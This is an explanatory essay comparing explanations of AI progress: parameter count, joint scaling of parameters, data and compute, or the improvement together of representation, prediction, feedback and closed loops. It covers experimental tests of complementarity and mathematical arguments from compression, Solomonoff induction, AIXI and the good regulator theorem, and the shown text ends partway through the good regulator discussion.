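# Does AI progress come mainly from parameter count, or from representation, prediction, feedback and closed loops together?

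## The competing views and the terms they use

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems have become far more capable since about 2020, and researchers disagree about why. Some credit the growing size of neural networks, or their size together with the data and computation used to train them. Others hold that a system advances when several capacities improve together: how it represents the world, how well it predicts, what feedback corrects it, and whether its actions affect the input it receives next. The dispute matters for the future because whatever produced the progress so far could plausibly also produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do any intellectual task a competent person can do.

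Forecasts depend on the answer. Someone who thinks that computation drives progress can extrapolate from budgets and chip production. The forum essay *My picture of the present in AI* attributes perhaps 60 to 80 percent of overall progress to algorithmic progress (better methods or data that give the same capability for less training computation). If so, a forecast from hardware alone would miss most of the trend. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates an acceleration to April 2024, after which the best score on the group's capability index grew almost twice as fast as before. Models that reason at length before answering arrived at roughly the same time, but the timing doesn't establish that they caused the acceleration.

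Funders face the question too. *The Scaling Hypothesis*, a 2020 essay by the writer Gwern, traces the strategies of OpenAI and DeepMind to their different answers. OpenAI bet on simple methods at large scale, while DeepMind, in Gwern's account, expected to have to invent the parts of a mind one by one.

The question matters most for regulation, because a limit works only if it restricts something that drives progress. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that companies agree on limits based partly on how well their models predict text. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for the rival company Anthropic that this metric leaves out reinforcement learning, a later stage of training. As Lorica (2026) summarises the reply in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, such a limit would give laboratories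 a reason to get more out of that later stage. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, thought it plausible that today's text predictors are already good enough for later training alone to turn one into a superhuman AI researcher, but they still supported the limit as one measure among several.

Rules based on the amount of computation have a similar problem. In *backslashN's Shortform*, the LessWrong forum user backslashN (2026) pointed to Anthropic's disclosure that most of its recent models were trained with no more than 10²⁶ operations, and feared that agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters would miss dangerous systems. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argued for restricting the computation that companies use for research experiments instead.

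### Parameters, data and compute

Nearly all current AI systems are neural networks. A neural network turns text or images into numbers, multiplies and adds those numbers through many layers, and turns the result into text, an image or a command. The multipliers are called parameters, and training adjusts them. GPT-3, a language model OpenAI announced in 2020, has 175 billion parameters.

Training data are the examples from which the network learns. For a language model they are mostly text, which developers cut into tokens (words or pieces of words). Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. For an ordinary language model, engineers estimate it with a simple formula:

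C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. Processing a token takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and working out how to correct the parameters takes about twice as many operations. GPT-3 was trained on roughly 300 billion tokens, so the formula gives about 3.15 × 10²³ operations. That agrees with the 3,640 petaflop/s-days given in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, where one petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day.

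The same formula shows how evidence about one quantity can be mistaken for evidence about another. If a developer doubles the parameters and keeps the amount of text the same, compute doubles too. To hold compute fixed, the developer would have to halve the text, so two quantities change either way. In some designs, such as mixture-of-experts networks, each token uses only a fraction of the parameters, so the total count can grow with little extra compute.

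### Pretraining and reinforcement learning

Language models usually go through two stages of training. In pretraining, the network works through an enormous body of text and at each point assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training procedure compares this estimate with the token that actually follows, then shifts the parameters slightly so that the right token would have had a higher probability. The average error is the pretraining loss:

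loss = −(1/D) × Σ log p(next token | the tokens before it)

A model that gave the right token a probability of one tenth every time would have a loss of log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits per token. Its perplexity would be 10, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. The loss is the logarithm of the perplexity, so researchers also report it as log-perplexity. A lower loss is better. The base model is the network that pretraining produces. A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's loss to its parameters, data or compute.

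In reinforcement learning, the model tries actions, such as writing a solution to a mathematics problem, and receives a reward that depends on the result. Training then makes the rewarded actions more likely. Kaplan describes this as the stage that teaches models, among other things, to solve science problems, write code and act as helpful and honest assistants. It can change a model's abilities a great deal without changing the parameter count. But it uses compute, so a gain from reinforcement learning can be evidence against the importance of parameters and still be consistent with the importance of compute.

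A trained model can also use more or less computation on each answer, for instance by varying how long it reasons or how many possible moves it searches. This is called test-time compute, and neither parameter count nor training compute measures it.

### Representation, prediction, feedback and closed loops

Suppose a user asks a language model for a program that sorts the dates in a file. The model writes the program and runs it, but the program stops with an error message because one line gives the month as a word where the others give a number. The model reads the message, rewrites the program and runs it again. This process involves representation, prediction, feedback and a closed loop.

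Representation means the internal states that encode features of a system's inputs and of the world. As the model processes the request, its layers compute numbers that encode, among other things, that the file holds calendar dates and that the program will receive them as text. After the error, these numbers have to encode that one line has a different format.

Prediction means estimating what the system has not yet observed. The model predicts each next token of the code, and it may also predict what the program will do when it runs. A world model is an internal model that predicts how an environment changes, including in response to actions. A coding model with a better world model might have predicted that a month could appear as a word.

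Feedback is information about how good an output was, which the system or its trainers use to correct later outputs. For example, an error message is feedback because it shows that a program failed and where.

In a closed loop, a system's actions change its later inputs, and the system responds to the change. For example, a model runs a program it has written and acts on the error message that the program produces. If the model had printed the program and stopped, the loop would have been open. A language model always takes in the tokens it has just written, so in a trivial sense its output always changes its input, but the loops at issue in this debate pass through something outside the model, such as a computer, a person or a room.

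Feedback and closed loops can occur separately, though they are easy to confuse because the error message serves as both feedback and the loop's return path. Developers can train a model by reinforcement learning on thousands of programming tasks, with automatic tests scoring every attempt, and then offer it in a service where it answers once and cannot run code. That model received plenty of feedback in training but works in an open loop. Pretraining also supplies feedback without a closed loop, since the procedure corrects every prediction but the model's predictions don't affect which text comes next. Conversely, a model whose parameters no longer change can work on a computer in a closed loop and repair its program within one session, yet start the next session having learned nothing permanent. A robot that turns its head is also in a closed loop, because its action changes what it sees,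 even if nobody scores the turn.

Representation and prediction also differ, although better representations usually help prediction. Gwern gives the example of a network that can either store tens of thousands of sums or encode a general procedure for addition. Both representations predict the stored sums equally well, but only the procedure gives the right answer to new sums.

### Three views in weak and strong form

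Each explanation of AI progress includes a claim about past progress and a stronger claim about general intelligence, and a person can accept the first without accepting the second.

| View | Weak form: progress so far | Strong form: general intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter view | Growth in parameter count has been the main driver. | A large enough network is sufficient, given ordinary data and training. |
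| Scale view | Parameters, data and compute, grown together, have been the main driver. | Growing all three with known methods is sufficient. |
| Joint view | Representation, prediction, feedback and closed loops, improving together, have been the main driver. | It is necessary that all four improve together. |

Few researchers defend the strong parameter view. Its best-known expression is a joke by the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, quoted in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, that judging by GPT-3, the answer to life, the universe and everything is 4.398 trillion parameters (2 to the power of 42). More often, people use parameter count as shorthand for scale in general, which did little harm while developers were increasing parameters, data and compute together.

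The strong scale view, which has serious adherents, is described by Kriuk (2026) in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* as the bet that the structure of general intelligence is hidden in the statistical regularities of large and varied datasets, and that a sufficiently large model will extract it. Kriuk grants that scale has let models cover a very wide range of tasks but objects that it has done almost nothing to help them change their own structure. A transformer (the standard design for language models) with 70 billion parameters remains a transformer even when a decision tree would suit the problem better. This objection is somewhat weaker now that models can write a decision tree as a program and run it. Rejecting the scale view also does not require accepting the joint view of the four capacities. Kriuk instead proposes removing hyperparameters, the settings that engineers choose by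 hand before training.

Scale could be sufficient for general intelligence even if representation, prediction, feedback and closed loops are all necessary for it. This would be the case if growth in parameters, data and compute brings better representation and prediction, and developers spend part of the compute on feedback and closed loops. Scale would then lead to general intelligence through these four capacities. Pachocki's view shows how close the two positions can be. He holds that most AI methods harness an intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large corpus, and he tracks that intelligence by the predictor's loss. Loss is a measure of prediction, and it can fall because of more parameters, more data, more compute or better methods. The disagreement is over whether the capacities develop on their own as systems grow or researchers have to work on each of them separately.

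The word "together" in the joint view adds the claim that improving one factor helps more when another is also improved, which economists call complementarity. Let A stand for the quality of a system's predictions and B for the quality of its feedback. If capability were A + B, a gain in prediction would raise capability by the same amount whatever the feedback. If it were A × B, the same gain would add more when feedback was better. If it were the smaller of A and B, then once A had reached B, better prediction would add nothing until feedback improved. Complementarity can also hold between method and scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers, in which a mixture-of-experts design makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations and 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵. In such a case it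 makes little sense to divide the credit between method and compute, because each makes the other more effective.

### What Sutton and Gwern claimed

People often cite *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) in support of ever larger networks. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argued from seventy years of AI research that general methods that exploit computation work best in the end, because computation keeps getting cheaper. According to Sutton, researchers repeatedly build their own knowledge of a field into their programs. This helps at first and pleases them, but progress then levels off, and a breakthrough eventually comes from the opposite approach of scaling up computation through search and learning.

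The essay never mentions parameter count, and its first example has little to do with it. The chess methods that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search and made little use of learning. Computer Go followed the same course twenty years later, but combined search with learning from self-play, in which a program improves by playing against itself. In speech recognition, statistical methods that used far more computation beat programs built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. Computer vision moved from hand-designed features to learned ones.

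Self-play is also a closed loop, because the program's moves determine which positions it faces next and the result of the game is feedback. Sutton's evidence for the power of computation therefore includes systems that supporters of the joint view would also cite. But his warning applies to one version of the joint view, in which engineers design the representations. Sutton wanted researchers to stop building in ways of thinking about space, objects or symmetries, and to build in only methods that let a system discover these for itself.

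Gwern's essay was a response to GPT-3, which could pick up new tasks from a few examples in its prompt although nobody had designed it to. It defines the scaling hypothesis as the idea that intelligence is "simple neural units & learning algorithms applied to diverse experiences" at a scale that was then out of reach. The argument depends on that diversity. Gwern wrote that neural networks are "lazy", in that they memorise fragments and rely on superficial cues when the data is small or uniform, and only a large and varied body of data makes general solutions the easier way to predict. In one supporting example, game-playing agents trained on hundreds of levels learned those levels and got worse at others, whereas agents trained on thousands began to cope with new ones.

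The essay also explains why predicting text might lead so far. A network first learns which letters are common, then which words exist, then which words go together, and each stage lowers its error by less than the one before. Always choosing the right pronoun for a named person, instead of guessing, would lower the error by less than 0.02 bits per character. After the easy gains, the remaining error comes from harder problems, such as whether ice cream in a freezer will melt, or who in a story is still alive. People predict English text at about 0.7 bits per character, and on this argument, a model that matched them would have to understand what they understand. Gwern had long found the argument unconvincing, since it does not show that a model could reach that level with any achievable amount of text or compute. Gwern changed position because GPT-3's results kept following the predicted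 curve.

Gwern also distinguishes a "strong" and a "weak" scaling hypothesis, but defines them differently from the forms in the table. Under the strong hypothesis, once researchers have a scalable design, they can simply train ever larger networks, and sophisticated behaviour will emerge as the easiest way to do well on all the tasks and data. This claim is broader than the parameter view because it includes the tasks and data as well as network size. Under the weak hypothesis, which Gwern attributes to DeepMind, researchers must still find the right algorithm for each part of a brain-like system, though each part can then scale. Gwern also speculated that a network a hundred times larger, trained on video and robotics data as well as text, might become the core of an agent that learns and plans across thousands of tasks. According to an editor's note from October 2025, this is roughly what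 happened. Such an agent has feedback and a closed loop, so Gwern anticipated both in the best-known statement of the scaling hypothesis.

### Shen's essays and the sources of the joint view

The joint view combines claims from several traditions and is not a single named theory. Its sources include cybernetics, the mid-twentieth-century study of control, which explained goal-directed behaviour through negative feedback. *Design of the Artificial* (2017) recounts that explanation. The joint view also draws on the computer scientist Yi Ma's closed-loop programme, which includes *On the Principles of Parsimony and Self-Consistency for the Emergence of Intelligence* (2022), and on the current research bets of Sutton and Yann LeCun.

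Two essays by Macheng Shen, a principal investigator at the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute who works on embodied intelligence (AI that acts through a body, such as a robot's), come close to stating the combined view. In the earlier one, *On some first principles of intelligence*, Shen traces AI progress to feedback, information and computation, and argues that an AGI must be an agent that interacts with its environment and collects feedback on its actions. In the essay's best example, a program that learns to drive purely by imitating recordings of human drivers collides far more often than those drivers did, because the recordings contain no information about unsafe states. The remedy is to include in training the situations that the program's own driving creates. Shen evidently saw no conflict between wanting closed loops and wanting scale, since in the same essay Shen agrees with Sutton that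 only search and learning scale, and blames hand-built assumptions for holding systems back as models and data grow.

Shen (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Intelligence and Contemporary AI*, goes further. The essay lists the language model GPT-5.2 Pro as an equal contributor: the motivation and core ideas came from Shen, who then worked with the model on the structure, the links to other literature and the drafting. Its thesis is that intelligence is the capacity of a physical system with limited resources to build, update and use a compressed model of its environment, one good enough to keep the system or its surroundings within some target range despite disturbances. Four coupled rules set out the kind of system it has in mind:

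1. The environment changes: xₜ₊₁ ~ P(xₜ₊₁ | xₜ, aₜ). The next state of the world depends, with some chance, on its present state x and on the system's action a.
2. The internal state changes: zₜ₊₁ = f(zₜ, oₜ; θₜ). The system combines its present internal state z with what it observes, o.
3. The system acts: aₜ = π(zₜ; θₜ). The internal state determines the action.
4. The system learns: θₜ₊₁ = L(θₜ, trajectory up to t). The slowly changing part θ, which includes the parameters, adjusts to the history of states and actions.

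In the programming example, x is the computer with its files, o is the text it returns, z is the network's internal state, and a is the command to run the program. When the model reads the error and tries again, the first three rules apply and θ stays fixed. The fourth applies only if someone trains the model on the episode, so the rules separate a closed loop in use from feedback in training. Shen treats supervised learning (training on fixed pairs of inputs and correct outputs) as a limiting case in which actions have no real effect on later observations, which removes that part of the loop.

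The essay also gives a condition for a good internal model. Let φ compress a state of the world, x, into an internal state. Let T be the change an action causes in the world, and T̂ the change the model predicts. Then φ(T(x)) should approximately equal T̂(φ(x)). In other words, compressing the state of the world after the action should give about the same result as compressing it before the action and then applying the model's predicted change. For example, the internal state can leave out the colour of the computer's case, but it must include whatever determines whether the program will crash.

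Shen calls this a working agenda and offers four conjectures. The first is that any agent that robustly achieves a varied family of goals must contain a predictive model sufficient for control. The second is that open-ended adaptation requires learning on more than one time scale, with errors passing between them. The third is that many abilities that seem to appear suddenly arise when gradually improving representations cross a threshold. The fourth is that the limit on a system's performance depends jointly on data, model capacity, time and the energy it can dissipate. The first conjecture supports the strong joint view for representation and prediction, while the fourth includes model size among the limiting factors. None of them addresses how the contribution of the four capacities compares with that of parameter count, or whether a gain in one capacity helps more when the others improve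 as well. A proof that capable agents need world models, for example, would support the first conjecture but would not test the claim about joint improvement.

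## What evidence would tell the views apart

The three views predict different results when a developer changes one thing and leaves the rest alone. Suppose a developer can double the compute used to train a language model, which is enough to double either the parameters or the text. If the parameter view is right, the model with more parameters should be clearly better than the one with more text. If the scale view is right, the model should improve most when the developer splits the extra compute between the two. If the joint view is right, doubling either one should help little while feedback and closed loops stay the same.

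More generally, capability is some function of size and the four capacities:

capability = f(S, R, P, F, L)

S stands for size, whose definition depends on the view, and the other letters stand for the quality of representation, prediction, feedback and closed loops. The views differ on which of these factors matter most and on the shape of f.

### Three ways for factors to combine

The five factors could combine as a weighted sum (the additive form), as a product (the multiplicative form) or as the smallest of them (the weakest-factor form). The parameter view fits an additive form with a heavy weight on S. The joint view requires the multiplicative form, the weakest-factor form or something between the two.

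Economists have one formula that covers all of these cases. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, apply it to AI research, whose inputs are compute for experiments, K, and researchers' labour, H:

output = (γKʳ + (1 − γ)Hʳ)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

The weight γ sets the importance of each input, and σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily one input can replace the other. When σ is very large, the formula is close to a weighted sum. At σ = 1 it becomes a product, and as σ falls towards 0 it approaches the smaller of the two inputs. Whenever σ is below 1, improving one input alone can raise output only up to a limit. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* gives a case with r = −0.2 (σ ≈ 0.83), in which an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software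 progress only about thirtyfold if compute stayed the same. If size and feedback combined in this way, even perfect feedback could improve a model of a given size only up to a limit.

### The two-by-two test

The simplest experiment that can detect complementarity compares a small model and a large one, each with and without feedback. The interaction is the gain from larger size when models have feedback minus the gain when they don't. The scores here are invented.

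| Pattern | Small, without | Large, without | Small, with | Large, with | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 40 | 50 | 55 | 65 | (65 − 55) − (50 − 40) = 0 |
| Size dominates | 40 | 60 | 42 | 62 | (62 − 42) − (60 − 40) = 0 |
| Complementarity | 40 | 42 | 55 | 80 | (80 − 55) − (42 − 40) = 23 |

In the complementarity row, size alone adds 2 points and feedback alone adds 15, but the two together add 40, so 23 points come from their interaction. The interaction is zero in the other two rows, which differ only in the separate gains. Size adds 10 points and feedback adds 15 in the additive row, while size adds 20 and feedback adds 2 in the row where size dominates. These gains depend on how much the experimenter changed each factor. A hundredfold increase in size could easily add more points than a slight improvement in feedback, so a fair comparison spends the same amount on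 each.

Computing the interaction requires all four models. In *TRACE* (2026), for example, a 35-billion-parameter model with extra training scored 0.757 on a diagnostic task, while a 122-billion-parameter model given only a prompt scored 0.283. This comparison doesn't show what the larger model would have scored with the same training. The interaction can also be negative, meaning that the factors partly substitute for each other. In *IR4RL* (2026), which studies models that write code to reproduce images, an 8-billion-parameter model's lead over a 4-billion-parameter model largely disappeared after reinforcement learning.

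Reinforcement learning can produce an interaction of either sign. In one common method, the model makes several attempts at a problem, and training strengthens those that did better than the group's average. If every attempt fails, or every attempt succeeds, the group gives training no direction. Wang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?*, give the probability that a group of G attempts contains both successes and failures, where p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds:

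1 − pᴳ − (1 − p)ᴳ

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that eight attempts include both successes and failures is 0.8 percent at p = 0.001, 57 percent at p = 0.1, and 8 percent at p = 0.99. If a larger model raises p from 0.001 to 0.1 on a hard problem, these useful groups become about seventy times as common, so size makes feedback more valuable. If it raises p from 0.1 to 0.99 on an easy problem, they become rarer, so size makes feedback less valuable. The same two models could therefore show complementarity on hard problems and the reverse on easy ones. When p is practically zero, feedback achieves nothing, as in the weakest-factor form. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes training runs that stalled in this way.

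A two-by-two test also covers only two factors. Finding that size and feedback interact, for example, would not show that closed loops matter too. Testing size and all four capacities at two levels each would take 32 combinations.

### How the choice of measure changes the answer

Suppose the four scores, in the same order, are 10, 20, 30 and 60. On the raw scale the interaction is (60 − 30) − (20 − 10) = 20, which looks like complementarity. But the larger model scored twice as much as the smaller one in both cases, so on a logarithmic scale the interaction vanishes:

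(ln 60 − ln 30) − (ln 20 − ln 10) = ln 2 − ln 2 = 0

Both calculations are correct. Feedback increased the gain from model size when measured in points, but did not change it when measured as a percentage. Researchers therefore have to choose the scale before they see the results.

Test scores make it harder to tell the views apart because they cannot exceed 100 percent. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analysed 809 language models and converted their scores to log-odds, ln(score/(1 − score)). On that scale, a rise from 85 to 95 percent counts about three times as much as a rise from 50 to 60. They warn that using raw scores to divide the credit for progress would bias the shares. Results also depend on how many attempts a test allows. In *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter model could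 do worse after reinforcement learning than a 1.5-billion one when the test allowed many attempts.

Whitfill and Wu had the same difficulty with research inputs. They used 27 yearly records from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Measuring research compute in operations, they estimated σ at 2.58, which would make compute and researchers good substitutes. When they instead measured compute by how many experiments near the size of the largest models it could run, the estimate was −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value that gives the weakest-factor form. They don't claim to know which version is right.

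Some interactions between size and feedback remain under any rescaling that keeps higher scores higher. This happens when size adds nothing without feedback but helps with it, for example if small and large models both score 40 without feedback but score 55 and 80 with it. It also happens when size helps with feedback and hurts without it. But when both factors help in every comparison, some rescaling will always remove the interaction, so the evidence for complementarity depends on how well the choice of scale is justified.

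### What else changes along with size

Much of the evidence on the largest models comes from comparing systems that different companies released at different times. Estimates of algorithmic progress rest on such comparisons, and those in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* range from about a 1.1-fold to a 300-fold saving in compute per year. Several things usually change along with size, so evidence for one view can look like evidence for another.

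Larger models are usually also trained on more text and with more compute. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90 percent of performance differences at the frontier to compute, which they calculate as 6 × N × D, where N is the parameter count and D is the number of training tokens. Their result is evidence for scale over methods, but it cannot separate the effects of parameters and data the way fitted scaling laws can when experimenters vary the two independently. Their main equation adds the effects of compute, release period and company, so it cannot detect complementarity. In a separate check, they allowed the effect of compute to differ between periods and found no significant difference. This is some evidence against an interaction between compute and the methods of each period, though the data end in March 2025 and exclude models that reason at length.

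New methods and larger models also arrive in the same years, so scores alone can't be used to tell which change helped. A method's benefit can grow with scale. Epoch AI cites an experiment in which the transformer's advantage in compute efficiency over an older design, the LSTM, rose from 6.3-fold to 26-fold as training compute grew thirtyfold. An analyst who assumes a steady yearly gain would mistake that growth for a series of new inventions.

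Small models can learn from the outputs of large ones, a technique called distillation. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of BERT's capability with 40 percent fewer parameters and 3 percent of the training compute. Because DistilBERT depended on a larger model, counting only its own training could understate how much size matters.

Companies often keep parameter counts secret, so Mertens and colleagues had to use outside estimates for the sizes of large proprietary models. Compute remained the main factor at the frontier when they left those models out. Such estimates can be far off. Willison (2025) published a correction reporting that Anthropic had contacted the writer of a published piece to say that its Sonnet 3.7 did not count as a 10²⁶-operation model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train.

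Even an accurate total for training compute can mislead, because it combines different kinds of training. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*, the reasoning training for OpenAI's early reasoning model o1 probably took less than a tenth of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4o, but gave far higher returns per operation. Such training adds little to the total, so an analyst who looks only at the total could overlook a large effect of feedback.

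Controlled experiments are the obvious way to tell the views apart. Ho and Whitfill argue for them in a related debate in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. Their proposals include randomised compute budgets and tests that isolate the contribution of data.

### Whether the joint view can be refuted

A critic may object that no result could count against the joint view. If a bigger network does better, supporters of that view can credit better representations, and if an agent does better, they can credit the loop. *BriLLM-MetaPred* (2026), which requires representation and prediction to arise from the same dynamics, treats a different form on other hardware as another implementation of its theory, not a refutation. That may be reasonable for hardware, but a theory that treated every rival design this way would be untestable.

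Supporters of the scale view can also make it true by definition. Researchers often express the benefit of a better method as an increase in "effective compute", which is the actual training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency. This measure is useful, but crediting all of its growth to scale counts better methods as scale, so a fair test has to count actual operations.

Supporters of the joint view must decide beforehand how to measure each capacity separately from the final score, or the view can't be tested. For representation, they could measure how accurately a simple program reads a given fact from the model's internal states. For closed loops, *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence* (2026) proposes bi-predictability, the fraction of the information in a system's observations, actions and outcomes that is shared among them. Supporters also need to state which outcome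 they will measure and on what scale, how large an interaction they expect, and what result would make them give up the claim.

The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) maintains that "closed-loop systems are for an open world, however small". This slogan could be read as a prediction that, when the environment keeps changing after training, a small system that keeps learning from its errors will eventually outperform a much larger one that has stopped learning. The prediction can be tested once someone specifies how small the system is, how much the environment changes and how long the comparison lasts.

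Šprogar (2025), in *Foundational Requirements for Artificial General Intelligence*, lists twelve requirements for general intelligence, with a public test for each. The system receives a stream of ten-bit patterns that have no meaning to it at first, and must learn to predict the next one. Failing any one test rules a system out as generally intelligent. A pass counts only if the developers did not know the tests, and Šprogar knows of no such pass. Šprogar hypothesizes that the requirements are necessary, and would reject this hypothesis if a demonstrably unintelligent system met all twelve. But that result would show only that the requirements are not sufficient. A generally intelligent system that failed one of them would refute the hypothesis directly. The strong joint view would likewise be false if a system reached general intelligence without, say, a closed loop.

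### Informative compute

Wang and colleagues propose a test that meets several of these conditions. Much training compute teaches a model nothing, as when all eight attempts at a problem fail, and they want to avoid that waste with a closed loop. A small, cheap predictor, which they call System-1, estimates how useful each problem or action would be. The expensive model, System-2, carries out only those above a threshold, and the results correct the predictor. Informative compute is the part of the total that goes to useful interactions:

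C_info(C) = ∫₀ᶜ ρ(c) dc

ρ(c) is the share of compute that goes to useful interactions when the run has used c operations. An interaction counts as useful if it clears a minimum the researchers set in advance. If ρ stays at a quarter, an ordinary run of 10²² operations uses 2.5 × 10²¹ of them on useful interactions. If ρ falls steadily from 50 to 10 percent as the model masters its tasks, the figure is 3 × 10²¹. With a perfect predictor, ρ is 1, so all of the compute goes to useful interactions.

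In the simplest case, ρ is constant in ordinary training, the predictor is perfect and free, and useless interactions leave the model unchanged. Selection then affects the loss in only one way:

loss with selection at C = ordinary loss at C/ρ

If ρ is a quarter, the selecting run reaches any given loss with a quarter of the compute, so its curve shifts left on a logarithmic compute axis without changing shape.

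The two views can be tested by plotting the loss of both runs against informative compute. If the curves coincide, selection has only avoided wasted compute. If the curve is steeper for the run with selection, additional compute reduces loss more inside the loop, as we would expect if compute and feedback are complementary. Wang and colleagues call this measurement the "decisive next step".

The experimenters would measure ρ on a separate sample of problems that the predictor had no part in choosing. Inferring ρ from the loss curve would make the test circular, because they could fit any slope by letting ρ vary as a suitable power of compute. Less noisy updates or a better order of problems could also produce a steeper curve, so they would have to show that differences in ρ account for the difference in slope. As of October 2026, nobody had measured how ρ changes during training, and the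 savings from existing selection methods were consistent with curves that coincide. The test concerns only the choice of experience, and it would have to include several model sizes to provide evidence about parameter count.

The table lists results that would favour each view, assuming equal spending and a scale chosen in advance.

| View | Results that would favour it |
|---|---|
| Parameter view | Extra parameters beat the same compute spent on more data, and better feedback or closed loops do not let a smaller model catch up. |
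| Scale view | Growing parameters and data together beats growing either alone, and better feedback or closed loops give about the same proportional gain at every scale. |
| Joint view | Size adds little without good feedback or a closed loop and much more with them, and loss falls more steeply against informative compute when a system selects its own experience. |

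## Mathematical arguments about prediction and action

Mathematics can settle some parts of the dispute without experiments. A theorem can show that every system with a certain ability must contain certain information, or that no system, however large, can learn certain things from a certain kind of data. But a theorem holds only under its assumptions, and some papers that people cite in this debate prove less than their titles suggest.

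### Prediction as compression

The mathematical case that prediction may be enough starts from the link between prediction and compression. In 1948 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, showed that a sender who assigns a symbol probability p can encode it in about −log₂ p bits, so more likely symbols get shorter codes.

Suppose a weather station reports sun, cloud, rain or snow each day. A code that treats all four alike needs 2 bits per report. If the station knows that they occur on 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 of days, it can use the codes 0, 10, 110 and 111, and the average length falls:

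½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 3 + ⅛ × 3 = 1.75 bits per day

Daily forecasts can shorten the reports further. If the station forecasts an 80 percent chance of rain and it rains, the report takes 0.32 bits instead of 3. If the station forecasts only a 5 percent chance and it rains, the report takes 4.3 bits.

The pretraining loss, measured in bits, is the average number of bits needed to encode each token using the model's predictions. Lowering the loss on a text from 2 bits per token to 1.5 therefore makes the compressed file a quarter smaller. The losses OpenAI has published for its models also measure compression.

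The receiver needs the same model to decode the file, and the model can be larger than the space the compression saves. GPT-3's 175 billion parameters take up 350 gigabytes at 16 bits each. But the sender doesn't have to send the parameters if both sides start with the same untrained network and train it on each passage after the passage arrives. Only the training program and the compressed text need to be sent. The file size then depends on how quickly the loss falls during training, and parameter count matters only insofar as it affects that speed.

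As Gwern argued, predicting text well can require understanding whatever produced it, and code lengths measure how much that understanding helps. Suppose a document gives the sum of 4,817 and 2,966. A model that treats all digits as equally likely needs about 3.3 bits for each of the answer's four digits, or 13.3 bits in all, while a model that can add needs almost none. Similarly, a model that keeps track of the board can rule out illegal moves when predicting the record of a chess game, and a model of a disease helps to predict the next test result in a patient's notes.

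The argument has two weaknesses. First, loss weights each ability by how often it helps, not by how much it matters. If such a sum occurs once in a million tokens, learning to add lowers the average loss by 0.000013 bits per token, too little to notice in a training curve. Second, some processes leave no usable trace in their output. For example, a short program can encrypt a message, but no practical predictor could work out the program from the encrypted text.

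### Solomonoff induction and AIXI

In the 1960s the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff took the argument to its limit. His ideal predictor considers every computer program that could have produced the data so far, and gives short programs more weight:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p), summed over all programs p whose output begins with x

To estimate the chance that the next bit is 1, Solomonoff induction takes the weight of the data so far with a 1 added at the end and divides it by the weight of the data so far. A 10-bit program has a weight of about one in a thousand and a 20-bit program about one in a million, so simple explanations dominate until the data contradict them.

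If a program of K bits generates the true probabilities, the expected sum of the predictor's squared errors over an endless sequence is at most about 0.35 × K. For a 1,000-bit program, the limit is about 347, so the expected number of predictions that are wrong by more than 10 percentage points is at most about 34,700. In this sense, prediction alone is enough to learn any pattern that a computer could generate. But no computer can run this predictor exactly, because no program can work out what every other program will eventually output.

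Even a perfect predictor does not choose actions. A farmer and a couple planning an outdoor wedding can use the same forecast of rain and want opposite things. AIXI, which Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, adds what is missing. It is an ideal agent that receives observations and rewards, and values each plan as follows:

value of a plan = Σ 2^(−length of q) × (total reward the plan would earn in q)

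Here q ranges over all programs that could be the environment, given the agent's actions and observations so far. The agent takes the first step of the best plan, observes the result, drops the programs whose predictions were wrong, and plans again.

AIXI partly supports both the scale view and the joint view. It fits the scale view because it is the kind of simple, general method Sutton favors and needs only unlimited computation, though it has no parameters to train. It fits the joint view because it combines prediction with feedback from rewards and a closed loop through its actions.

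The closed loop makes learning possible, but also makes it harder. The choice of programming language affects which programs are short, but a Solomonoff predictor recovers from a bad choice because it keeps receiving data. In 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter showed that AIXI may never recover. With some languages, the agent starts out nearly certain that any departure from its routine will permanently end all reward. It therefore never departs from the routine, so it never receives the observation that would correct the error.

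### The good regulator theorem

Supporters of the joint view need a result in the other direction, from successful action to an internal model. The oldest candidate comes from cybernetics. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, considered a system in state S, a regulator that responds with an action R, and an outcome Z that depends on both. A thermostat, for instance, responds to the weather with heating or cooling, and the outcome is the temperature of the room. They counted regulation as successful when the outcome's entropy is as low as possible:

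H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

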